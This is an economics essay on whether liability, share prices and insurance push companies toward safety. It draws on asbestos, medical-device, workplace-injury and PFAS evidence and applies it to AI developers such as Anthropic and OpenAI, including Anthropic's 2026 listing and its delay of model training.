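The asbestos litigation gives some idea of the distortion. Plaintiffs named at least 6,000 companies, and 61 of them, about 1 percent, went bankrupt. For many of the rest, insurance covered most of the cost and investors had little reason to reprice the shares. Someone who knew only the Johns-Manville case would think that asbestos lawsuits usually bankrupted the defendant.

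Choosing famous disasters also leaves out false alarms such as Celebrex. On 17 December 2004, less than three months after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Pfizer announced that a trial had found more heart problems among people taking high doses of Celebrex, its similar painkiller. Pfizer's shares fell 11 percent. The company kept the drug on the market with a stronger warning, and in 2016 a trial of 24,000 patients found moderate doses no worse for the heart than two older painkillers. In 2004 investors had no reliable way to know that Celebrex would turn out differently from Vioxx.

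The omission that matters most for market discipline has the opposite effect. A sample like this one leaves out any company that fixed a dangerous product early because its managers feared what a lawsuit would do to the shares. So the 47-year delays show that investors can miss a danger for that long, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require comparing companies that faced more liability with similar companies that faced less, whether or not anything went wrong.

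## Whether the cost of liability changed what firms did

Several economists have made comparisons of this kind, but most measured profits, patents or share prices, and only a few measured safety. Liability can change conduct through the share price only if a lower price also matters to the people who run the company.

### How a low price reaches managers

Liability affects firms' decisions most directly through executive pay. A chief executive who owns a million shares in the careless company in the two-company example is $2 million poorer than if the company had run its tests. But many executives also receive options, which let them buy shares later at a fixed price, and options can reward skipping the tests.

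Suppose an executive holds shares and options to buy more at $97 each. If the company runs the tests, a share is worth $99 and an option $2. If it skips them, there is a 90 percent chance that a share is worth $100 and an option $3, and a 10 percent chance that an accident cuts the share price to $70 and makes the options worthless. Skipping the tests therefore lowers the average value of a share by $2, to $97, and raises that of an option by 70 cents, to $2.70.

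A low share price also makes a company cheaper to buy, and a new owner can replace the managers. Union Carbide faced this threat after gas from its pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984 and its shares fell. A year later a smaller chemical company, GAF, made a hostile bid. Union Carbide fought it off by borrowing billions of dollars to buy back more than half of its shares, and it sold its battery business and other consumer brands.

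Shareholders can vote against directors, though Bayer's chief executive kept his job after losing a shareholder vote in 2019. Lenders can charge a risky company higher interest. Their contracts often contain covenants, which are promises about the borrower's finances. If a company breaks one, its lenders can demand early repayment, which usually gives them a say in how it operates. Large investors can also ask managers directly for changes, with the implied threat of selling their shares or voting against the board.

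### What asbestos defendants did under pressure

Taillard (2013), in *The disciplinary effects of non-debt liabilities*, studied companies whose asbestos costs jumped after the US Supreme Court threw out a class settlement in 1999. Most claims concerned operations that had ended more than twenty years earlier, so the lawsuits hurt the companies' finances without affecting demand for their current products. This makes it easier to see the effect of financial pressure alone.

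An earlier version, Taillard's *Thriving in the midst of financial distress?* (2008), describes 270 listed companies that mentioned asbestos lawsuits in their filings. About two-thirds reported no cost of their own, largely because they were insured. Only 15 became financially distressed, meaning they lost their usual sources of funding.

Shares in those 15 companies fell by about 70 percent in the year the trouble began. Every company with a credit rating suffered a severe downgrade, and all but two stopped paying dividends. The companies responded quickly, with almost all selling side businesses and about half replacing their management. The number of employees relative to sales fell by about a quarter. Profit margins dropped but recovered within two years. Taillard estimated the median indirect cost of distress, such as lost business, at 3.3 percent of a company's earlier value, which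 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A large enough liability can make managers change a company. Taillard calls the effect disciplinary, but the asbestos companies in the study changed by selling divisions and employing fewer people. The study measures only finance, and it couldn't have shown whether the companies became more careful with asbestos, because they had given it up long before.

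Small liabilities had little effect on companies' ability to raise money. Most companies that paid asbestos claims spent less than 5 percent of their operating profits on them and reported no trouble raising money. OpenAI's current lawsuits would cost about 0.25 percent of its value, on the rough estimate given earlier, so its position is closer to that of those companies than to that of the 15.

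Hadlock and Sonti (2011), in *Financial Strength and Product Market Competition*, found that when one company's asbestos liabilities rose unexpectedly, its close competitors' shares fell, even though rivals might be expected to gain. When those liabilities shrank, the competitors' shares rose. Hadlock and Sonti conclude that a company with large fixed debts competes more aggressively. Limited liability may be one reason, since owners close to losing everything have less to lose from a gamble.

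This study also measures only share prices, but it raises the possibility that an AI developer with a huge legal bill would cut prices or bring forward its next release to pay for it. More careful rivals would then be under pressure to do the same.

### Suppliers that walked away

Liability can also make a company abandon a market. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied medical implants such as heart valves and replacement joints. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its product failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. In a January 1993 letter that Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont told implant makers that it was changing its supply policy because of "unpredictable and excessive costs". Other suppliers withdrew as well.

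Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others, excluding jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits. Innovation in polymers did not decline, even at DuPont. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability unless they helped to design or make the implants, and implant patenting recovered over the following four to five years.

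The study measures innovation. Some patients lost access to implants that would have helped them, a loss the study estimates at $4.1 billion a year or more, but others may have avoided implants that would have failed. Nobody has worked out whether the losses outweigh the gains.

DuPont had kept using PFOA in 1984, when the expected legal bill was small compared with $1.1 billion of profit. Implants brought in very little, so even a modest risk made it leave that market. Galasso and Luo think AI could have the same problem, because its start-ups are small, depend on large suppliers and might go bankrupt if sued. A developer that sells model access to thousands of small companies could cut off the riskiest, such as those giving medical advice, long before it slowed work on the model itself.

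### Devices that seem to have become safer

Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020 in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024). When a company was defending a mass tort over one type of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to ask regulators to approve a new device of that type. Competitors that had not been sued cut back by about half as much. The litigation lasted seven years on average, and new products returned soon after it ended.

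The devices that companies launched during the lawsuits had fewer reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths than earlier ones. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of the reports, and both measures improved further for devices launched after the cases ended. These results are encouraging but far from conclusive, because the study had no data on how many patients received each device, so a product that few doctors used would look safe. Doctors may also have kept the newer devices away from their sickest patients. Patents give some independent support, since companies shifted their research towards safety during the lawsuits, though they shifted back afterwards.

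Firms delay launching new devices partly because their lawyers warn that plaintiffs may present a redesign as proof that the old version was defective. An AI developer facing a lawsuit over its chatbot might hesitate to fix the fault for the same reason.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied what happened when American regulators relaxed their rules for some types of medical device. Severe incidents did not increase overall, and they fell where companies faced more liability. Liability seems to have prevented some of the harm that regulatory approval had prevented before.

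These results are the best evidence that liability makes products safer. They don't show that share prices were responsible, because managers facing thousands of injury claims have good reason to redesign a product whatever happens to the share price.

### When safety has to compete for money

Market discipline works by making careless companies poorer, and poorer companies may spend less on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tested this by matching injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 to the finances of the listed companies that owned those workplaces. A company whose debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets had 5.6 percent more injuries the next year, compared with the average rate. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5 percent.

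Dangerous companies might simply borrow more, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events unrelated to safety that changed how much cash companies had: a 2004 tax holiday, the financial crisis and large swings in the price of oil. Injuries generally fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8 to 12 percent.

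Companies were worth about 6 percent less for each standard deviation increase in their injury rate. So investors seem to have marked down dangerous employers, perhaps because accidents stop work and force companies to pay higher wages. Companies that were short of cash still cut safety spending, which is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to prove.

Pressure from lenders and shareholders seems to make workplaces less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces became more dangerous after a company broke a loan covenant and its lenders gained influence, and attributes this to the cost-cutting the lenders demanded. The accounting researchers Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at companies that met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts, which suggests that managers had cut back on safety to meet the forecasts.

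More money does not always make firms safer, though. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines rose when the price of the metal went up, which made each hour spent on safety cost more in lost output. When mines received extra cash without any change in the value of their output, injuries fell. AI developers may be more like the mines facing higher prices, since a month of testing is expensive when customers are waiting and rivals are about to launch.

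The effect of a penalty therefore depends on whether the company can still reduce it. An asbestos defendant in 2000 could not shrink its bill by being careful, so the lawsuits only took money away. In the two-company example, the company can avoid $3 billion of expected liability by spending $1 billion on tests. But if it has no cash and lenders refuse to provide any, it may skip the tests even though they would save three times what they cost.

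### Why 3M left PFAS

In December 2022, 3M announced that it would stop making PFAS by the end of 2025. Investors had been asking chemical companies to do this, so the case is a natural test of whether their demands work.

The British fund manager Aviva Investors began asking chemical companies about "forever chemicals" in 2020 and "came up against a brick wall", according to its analyst Eugenie Mathieu (Aviva Investors, 2023). It then recruited other investors. According to Insurance Journal's *Call to Phase Out 'Forever Chemicals' Gains Investor Momentum* (2022), 47 investors managing $8 trillion wrote to 54 chemical companies in September 2022, warning about litigation among other risks. Three months later, 3M announced that it would stop making the chemicals. Aviva credits investor pressure for the decision, along with lawsuits, concern for reputation and coming regulation.

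Investors play a smaller part in 3M's own account. Its press release (3M, 2022) cites regulation and "changing stakeholder expectations". A longer explanation from 3M has a heading for investors, but the reason given there is that PFAS had hurt the company's results.

The best evidence about the letter's effect comes from the other companies that received it. ChemSec, the environmental group that coordinates the campaign, ranked the large chemical companies that year and found that only four had a plan to phase out persistent chemicals. If the letter had been enough, more should have had a plan. A decision to close factories and write off up to $1 billion of assets in one quarter also probably took more than three months to prepare, although 23 investors had made a similar request the year before.

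Regulators had already hit 3M harder than most of its peers. The Flemish government ordered it to halt PFAS production at its Belgian plant in October 2021, and 3M agreed in July 2022 to spend €571 million on the clean-up, according to CHEManager's *3M Agrees PFAS Clean-up with Flemish Government* (2022). The European Union was considering a ban on all PFAS. Mike Roman, 3M's chief executive, told Kary and Beene that "we don't see a viable business in the future" (*3M says it will stop producing 'forever chemicals'*, 2022).

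Lawsuits made 3M's decision to stop making PFAS easier. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that PFAS could cost the company about $30 billion, though most of that was for past pollution. As at DuPont in 1984, the decision depended on the extra liability from continuing production. 3M earned roughly $210 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation on PFAS sales of about $1.3 billion, a margin of about 16 percent. If each further year of production added more than $210 million to 3M's expected liability, stopping was worthwhile even before counting regulation. With three new lawsuits a day naming 3M, managers could easily have believed it did.

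Regulation and lawsuits together seem enough to explain the decision, and the letters probably added little. The influence of the share price is harder to judge because the earplug lawsuits were also hurting 3M's shares, which had fallen about 31 percent that year. The shares slipped another 0.4 percent on the morning of the announcement, so investors did not reward the company for leaving.

3M's earlier experience may have discouraged it from acting sooner, because a company that stops selling a dangerous product can draw attention to what it has already sold. 3M had phased out one widely used PFAS chemical by 2002, after studies pointed to harm, and Kary and Beene report that this set off about 2,000 lawsuits.

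3M stopped making PFAS on schedule, cutting 1,200 jobs, though it still buys some parts that contain them (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule*, 2026). Like the withdrawals by Bayer and Johnson & Johnson, the exit involved a small part of the company's sales. It came more than forty years after 3M warned DuPont about birth defects in rats.

### Investors who own a bit of everything

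Some investors have a reason to care about harm a company will never pay for. A large index fund owns shares in thousands of companies, so when one of them damages the others, the fund loses money on their shares.

Suppose the careless company's accident would also do $100 billion of damage that no court would make it pay for, and $40 billion of that would fall on other listed companies. With a 10 percent chance of an accident, those companies' expected loss is $4 billion. A fund that owns 5 percent of every listed company gains $50 million from the $1 billion saved on tests but expects to lose $200 million on its other shares. In principle, the fund should therefore want the tests even if victims can't sue or the company is judgment-proof.

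Some evidence suggests that such investors have an effect. Azar, Duro and colleagues (2021) found that companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held larger stakes later emitted less carbon, and that the three firms focused their lobbying of companies on the biggest emitters. In the same year, all three backed candidates for ExxonMobil's board proposed by Engine No. 1, a small fund that owned about 0.02 percent of the oil company, and three of the candidates were elected. However, ExxonMobil later bought Pioneer, a large oil producer, for about $60 billion. The emissions study also can't fully separate the funds' influence from other differences between companies.

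Investors in the PFAS campaign mostly argued from the manufacturers' own interests, even though the campaign should have been a good case for the argument about diversified investors, since water companies, food producers and insurers all bear some of the cost of pollution. The investors' 2023 letter, reported in ChemSec's *New asbestos warning to chemical sector from investors* (2023), compared PFAS to asbestos and warned that liability could harm the companies that made and sold it. Aviva also responded as an ordinary stock picker would. Among makers of heating and cooling equipment, it preferred Trane, which had no exposure to PFAS in firefighting foam, to Carrier and Johnson Controls. It also owned Xylem, a water treatment company that stood to gain from the clean-up, which shows that a diversified investor can profit from harm as well as lose from it.

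The managers of these funds also have little to gain personally. In the example, the fund gains $150 million if the company runs the tests. A manager who charges 0.05 percent a year would earn an extra $75,000, which might pay for a few days of lawyers' time.

The same funds also own the chip makers, cloud companies and data centre builders whose share prices depend on AI growing fast. If a delay for safety testing took 1 percent off $10 trillion of such shares, their owners would lose $100 billion, twenty-five times the expected damage to other companies in the example. Diversified owners might still want to prevent a catastrophe large enough to crash the whole market, but they could easily prefer faster development to preventing smaller accidents.

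### Who can overrule an AI developer's managers

Even a determined group of shareholders would find it very hard to replace the board of a major American AI developer.

| Developer | Who controls it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders and a trust | The founders have 50.1% of the votes and elect three directors. The trust elects four |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | It appoints the whole board, though it owned only about 26% of the company after the October 2025 reorganisation |
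| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 79% of the votes before the company listed |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% of the votes |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half of the votes |

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' majority comes from a single special share held by a company they own together (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If most of the seven founders can't agree, that share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. This is one of the few situations in which public investors could decide who sits on the board.

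The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. The trust's members, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, choose their own successors. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, the board can call a vote of Anthropic's employees when the trust picks one specific director of the four, or removes that director without alleging misconduct.

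It is less clear whether shareholders could get rid of the trust. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no way to do so in the company's pre-listing certificate of incorporation and suspects that any such power is in the trust agreement, which is not public. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The founders hold half of the votes, so such a majority would probably need their support. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the arrangement.

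Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose against profit. This protects directors from investors who might sue because a safety decision cost them money. Delaware law lets shareholders sue a listed company of this kind for neglecting its public purpose if they hold at least $2 million of its stock, which was about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price. But courts are unlikely to overrule directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it. Such companies must also report regularly on how they have served the people they affect, and Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

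OpenAI's foundation has similar freedom. Under the terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted in 2025, directors deciding safety and security questions must consider only the company's mission, and a safety committee can stop a release. The founders of SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet have control but no duty to put safety first, so safety decisions there depend largely on what the founders want.

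These structures block hostile takeovers and make it almost impossible for outside shareholders to vote out the board. They weaken market discipline, but they would also protect a careful manager when investors reward carelessness, as they may if accidents are hard to trace. A founder who wanted to run the tests could do so regardless of the share price.

The share price can still affect these companies through pay and their need for new money. Founders hold much of their wealth in shares, and the companies use shares to recruit and keep researchers. Anthropic may soon have to sell more shares or borrow to meet its computing commitments. If investors discounted the shares for legal risk, managers whom shareholders cannot dismiss would lose money.

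## What the shares of AI developers have shown so far

Founders who control an AI company still lose money when its shares fall, so it matters whether legal risk affects the share price. Anthropic's shares offer the best evidence because it is the first listed company that does little besides build frontier models. That evidence covers only ten trading days, up to 3 December, and the shares rose by 8 percent or more on at least four of them.

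### The offering

Anthropic first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. On 18 November 2026 it set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares on sale from 825 million to 980 million (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Buyers had three weeks beforehand to read the 93 pages of risk factors in its filing. Days before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The shares closed their first day just above $97, a gain of 17 percent, while the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

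Anthropic's price gains don't prove that investors didn't care about the dangers. An event study can't measure their reaction to the filing because Anthropic had no public price before it. The bankers who suggested $70 to $78 knew what was in the filing, so their range may already have included a discount for legal risk. The later increase shows only that demand was stronger than they expected. The first-day gain is also ordinary, since companies usually price new shares a little low. American offerings since 1980 have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day.

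Investors who hesitated gave reasons other than liability. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, calling the valuation "too rich for our tastes". He was uncertain how well Anthropic could hold off competitors and how large its market would become. Those questions dominate the price of a company whose revenue for the first nine months of the year rose from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion.

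### Two weeks of prices

| Date | Share price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 (offer price) | |
| 19 November | just over $97 | +17% |
| 25 November | below $83 | −14% or worse over four trading days |
| 27 November | $91.88 | about +11% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% |
| 2 December | $111.78 | +5% over two trading days |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +8% |

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, blames the fall in late November on a scandal around Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, which set off a sell-off across an industry that investors already doubted. Anthropic's own actions had little to do with the fall.

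Anthropic's total value depends on which shares are counted. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives $1.58 trillion at the 3 December price, which implies about 13 billion shares. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the offering implies about 18 billion, probably because it includes options and other securities that could become shares later. Counting 13 billion shares, the company was worth about $1.08 trillion at the offer price. The estimates below also use 13 billion, and using 18 billion would raise each of them by almost 40 percent.

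### The delay of 30 November

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. The shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and 15.9 percent by the close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise was worth about $84 billion at the open and about $190 billion at the close.

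Expected liability can't plausibly explain a rise that large, though the rise would be the best evidence yet for market discipline if investors were rewarding safety. Shareholders can lose at most the whole company. Suppose investors believed on Friday that an accident might wipe it out, and believed on Monday that the delay had removed the danger entirely. For the shares to rise 7 percent, investors must have put the chance of a wipeout at about 6.5 percent on Friday, and for a rise of 15.9 percent, at almost 14 percent. If they thought the delay removed only a tenth of the danger, even the 7 percent rise requires a chance of about 41 percent, and nobody who believed that would have held the shares at Friday's price.

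Safety could have raised the share price in other ways. For instance, businesses may prefer a careful supplier, and a company that slows down voluntarily might face gentler regulation. But several other things happened that day, and each could have moved the shares.

Rumours spread over the weekend that an AI company, probably Anthropic, had found a way to break RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects much of the internet. Reuters reported on Monday that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption, and Tangermann gives this as the main reason for the rise. Shares in security companies, which would sell the repairs, also jumped. Palo Alto Networks gained 10.1 percent and CrowdStrike 8.3 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

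The Nasdaq index rose 1.4 percent. Anthropic had no trading history, so the rule is to assume an alpha of zero and a beta of one, which gives an abnormal return of about 14.4 percent. That figure is probably too high, because AI shares were recovering from the sell-off. Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) reported that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose almost 9 percent. Measured against CoreWeave, Anthropic's abnormal return was only about 7 percent.

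MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was due to add Anthropic to its global indexes after Monday's close, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares at around that time. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) connected the change with Friday's 11 percent rise and a further rise of more than 3 percent before Monday's open. Index funds like to trade as near to the closing price as they can, and the rise in the last minutes of Monday's trading fits this explanation well. A Reuters report published twelve minutes before the close put the shares at $102, and they finished at $106.45, a gain worth about $58 billion.

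Friday's rise came before the announcement and was more than half as large as Monday's, which also shows that a single large move proves little.

The delay may also have been too short to cost investors much. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5 billion every six weeks in the first nine months of 2026. Losing all of that would have cost less than half a percent of the company's value, and the delay did not stop sales of existing models. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If investors had agreed with him, the shares should have fallen, unless investors thought the benefits were larger than the cost. A rise after a cheap precaution is weak evidence of how they would respond to an expensive one, such as giving up the $5 billion of extra business in the two-company example.

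### What the following days added

On Monday evening Anthropic published results much milder than the encryption rumour. Betz reported in *Anthropic AI tests future encryption limits* (2026) that Anthropic's unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical shortcut in standards designed to resist quantum computers. Quantum computers capable of such attacks do not exist yet. If the rumour had driven the rise, some of the gain should have disappeared on Tuesday, once investors knew the truth.

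*Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the shares were holding their gains on Tuesday morning. By Wednesday's close they were 5 percent above Monday's. This is the best argument for the safety explanation, because the rumour was no longer true by Tuesday but Amodei's announcement was.

That point is weak, however, because encryption stayed in the news. On Wednesday, Anthropic and seven other technology companies called for faster adoption of the newer encryption standards. On Thursday, Cloudflare, an internet security company, was up 17 percent at midday and Anthropic's shares reached a record intraday high, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Even the milder result showed what Anthropic's unreleased models could do, which investors may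 have valued.

Tangermann suggests that Monday's buyers believed Anthropic had a model that could cripple the web's security. If so, the shares rose partly because investors thought the company had become more dangerous. The 15.9 percent rise could therefore reflect a reward for caution or for a hazardous capability, and these explanations lead to opposite conclusions about market discipline.

Monday's minute-by-minute prices might separate the effects of the essay and the Reuters report if the two came out far enough apart, but that would still be only one observation. A convincing test would need many safety announcements from several developers, including some costly ones and some made on days with little other news.

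### Watching OpenAI through its shareholders

The incident most clearly connected to liability was the attack on Hugging Face in July, which was followed by California's lawsuit on 16 November. Both concerned OpenAI, which is not publicly traded. The nearest substitutes for an OpenAI share price are the share prices of its listed shareholders, above all Microsoft, which owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after the October 2025 reorganisation, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

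Microsoft's share price could hardly have shown the effect of either event. If investors were certain that California would win the $5 billion in penalties from the earlier example, Microsoft's 27 percent of the loss would be $1.35 billion, less than 0.05 percent of a company worth $3 trillion. Its shares can move that much within seconds for no reason. A researcher therefore couldn't tell from a calm day for Microsoft after the lawsuit whether investors had priced it. A court order suspending OpenAI's tests might cost more, but Microsoft would still bear only part of the loss.

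SoftBank is more exposed, and its shares respond to news about OpenAI. On 4 December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20 percent below its target for the quarter (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). SoftBank's shares went from an early gain of 15 percent to a loss of 7 percent by the end of trading in Tokyo, a fall of about 19 percent from the high (Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026). The report explains only part of that fall, because AI shares were dropping across Asia that day.

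By the earlier rough estimate, all the private and state lawsuits against OpenAI except California's would cost about 0.25 percent of the company's value. Even if investors had priced those suits perfectly, SoftBank's share price would have moved far less than it did after one disappointing revenue figure.

### How ChatGPT's release moved other companies

Few AI developers are publicly listed, so economists have studied companies that use AI. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) argue in *The Social Risks of Generative AI* that investors already charge those companies for AI's dangers.

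They start with a model in which AI makes a company more productive but also exposes it to sudden losses, such as a data breach or a lawsuit over discrimination. The chance of such a loss is

p = p₀ + η·z·(1 − s)²

where p₀ is the chance for a company that uses no AI, z is how much AI it uses, s is how well it manages social risks (both from 0 to 1), and η sets how much the danger grows. Suppose p₀ is 1 percent and η is 8 percent, and take a company that uses AI as heavily as possible. With the worst management its chance of a loss is 9 percent. With middling management it is 3 percent, and with the best it is 1 percent. Most of the benefit comes from fixing the worst companies.

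In the model, a badly run company has a lower share price because investors subtract the expected loss from its future earnings and also demand a higher return for bearing the risk of a disaster.

Ceccarelli and Wang tested this on American companies outside the technology industry, using the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as the event. They measured how well each company managed its risks by its pre-release ESG score, a rating of its environmental, social and governance record. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, cumulative abnormal returns were -2.9 percent for companies in the bottom fifth of ESG scores and about 1 percent for those in the top fifth.

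Several details fit the idea that investors were worried about AI:

- The gap was larger among companies more exposed to AI.
- Ratings for social matters, especially privacy and data security, accounted for it, and environmental ratings did not.
- Options that pay out after a crash became relatively more expensive for companies with poor social ratings.
- Low-rated companies fell behind again in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman amid reports of a dispute over safety.

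But the main test uses the same event date for every company, so one coincidence could produce the whole pattern. On the day ChatGPT came out, the chairman of the Federal Reserve hinted at smaller interest rate rises and the whole market jumped. Low-rated companies may have responded differently to that news. The Altman result helps because it adds a second date.

Ceccarelli and Wang found that analysts did not change their earnings forecasts, so they attribute the fall in prices to investors demanding a higher return. From January 2023 to December 2024, a strategy of buying AI-exposed companies with low scores and selling those with high scores earned about 55 percent, which they read as compensation for the risk. That is roughly 24 percent a year, far more than a 4-point gap in prices can explain. If investors want 8 percent a year from a company forever, a 4 percent lower price implies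 that they now want about 8.3 percent. Most of the strategy's return seems more likely to come from luck, or from an overreaction in 2022 that investors later reversed.

The study also deliberately leaves out developers, and its losses include fines and reputational harm as well as legal damages. Its most useful implication for developers is the indirect one that if careless use of AI lowers a bank's or retailer's share price, that company has a reason to buy safer models.

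A 2024 event study found that share prices fell after AI service failures, and fell further at small firms and in recent years. The size effect matches what Lott and Karpoff found for punitive damages suits, and it is what one would expect if a failure costs roughly the same amount at a small firm as at a large one. A loss of $50 million is 5 percent of the value of a $1 billion company but a tiny fraction of Anthropic's. The larger falls in recent years could mean that investors have begun to take AI failures more seriously, or that the failures have become worse.

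### Settlements beside share price moves

| Amount | Total | Per Anthropic share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 11 cents |
| Rough estimate for the lawsuits against OpenAI | $3.2 billion | 25 cents |
| Meta's settlement with the states over child safety | $18 billion | $1.38 |
| Anthropic's rise at the open on 30 November | $84 billion | $6.43 |
| Anthropic's fall from 19 to 25 November | over $180 billion | over $14 |
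| Anthropic's rise over the whole of 30 November | $190 billion | $14.57 |

If a court ordered Anthropic to pay as much as Meta did, the payment would be less than a tenth of what the company gained on one Monday. Nobody has yet had to pay for an AI accident large enough to stand out in the table.

### Why growth can hide liability

A share price can include expected liability in full without anyone being able to see it there. Investors value a growing company with some version of this formula:

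value = next year's cash flow ÷ (r − g) − expected liability

If a company will generate $45 billion in cash next year, investors could earn 10 percent elsewhere (r), and they expect its cash flow to grow 7 percent a year (g), then before liability it is worth $45 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.07), or $1.5 trillion.

The careless company's $3 billion of expected liability would reduce its $1.5 trillion value by 0.2 percent, and raising the growth forecast from 7 percent to 7.006 percent would offset that loss. Nobody can forecast growth that precisely. Even a 1 percent chance of losing everything would reduce the value by only $15 billion, which a forecast of 7.03 percent would offset. Lowering the forecast to 6 percent would reduce the value by $375 billion.

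Averaging over many events would eventually reveal the discount, but it would take a very long time. If a developer's shares have a daily standard deviation of 5 percent, which is low compared with Anthropic's first two weeks of trading, a researcher would need about 2,500 similar events to distinguish a 0.2 percent fall from chance.

Growth and liability can also rise together. Suppose a developer reveals a model that can find flaws in almost any software, and investors expect it to bring $100 billion of new business and $10 billion of new damages. The company's market value would rise by $90 billion. The share price would reflect the expected damages, but an observer would see only the gain. The encryption rumours may have affected share prices in this way.

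In principle, the developer still has an incentive to run safety tests. If $1 billion of tests would remove the $10 billion of expected damages without delaying the model, running them would make the company worth $9 billion more, and a manager who understands this should run them however fast the company is growing. But the manager would have to work this out from the company's own estimates, because the board could not tell from the share price whether investors had noticed the tests. A gain of $9 billion is about 0.6 percent of the value of a $1.5 trillion company, and Anthropic's shares moved by more than ten times that on several of their first days of trading.

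## Insurance and catastrophe bonds as a second price of AI risk

An insurance premium could reveal a danger that is hard to see in a developer's share price, which also reflects expected growth. An insurer pays when a developer causes an accident and gains almost nothing when the developer's sales grow, so its premium depends on accident risk alone. The careless company's $3 billion of expected liability would be too small to distinguish from the daily share price movements of a $1.5 trillion developer. An insurer that understood the danger would charge that company at least $3 billion for full cover and the careful company almost nothing.

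Insurers have sometimes acted on a danger early. Johns-Manville's insurers refused to renew its policies six years before it went bankrupt. But insurers can also be badly wrong, as their inadequate reserves for asbestos claims showed.

### How an insurer sets a premium

premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of capital + profit margin

The expected loss is the chance of a claim times its size. Expenses include brokers' commissions and the cost of handling claims. Capital is money the insurer keeps for bad years, and the investors who provide it want a higher return than government bonds pay.

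Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 drivers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $100,000 crash. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and because the crashes are independent, the total will almost never exceed $13 million, so the insurer needs about $3 million of capital. If investors want an annual return 6 percentage points above that of government bonds, the capital adds $180,000 a year, bringing premiums to about $10.2 million before expenses and margin.

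Now suppose the insurer covers 10,000 businesses that all use the same AI model, and there is a 1 percent chance that a single flaw costs each of them $100,000 in the same year. The expected loss is still $10 million, but a bad year costs $1 billion. Holding that much capital costs about $60 million, so premiums rise to $70 million, seven times the expected loss. This kind of shared exposure is realistic, because three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by researchers and insurers.

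Most of this premium pays for capital, so improving safety lowers it only slightly. If the developer halved the chance of the flaw, the expected loss would fall by $5 million, but the insurer would still have to be able to pay $1 billion, so the premium would fall by only 7 percent.

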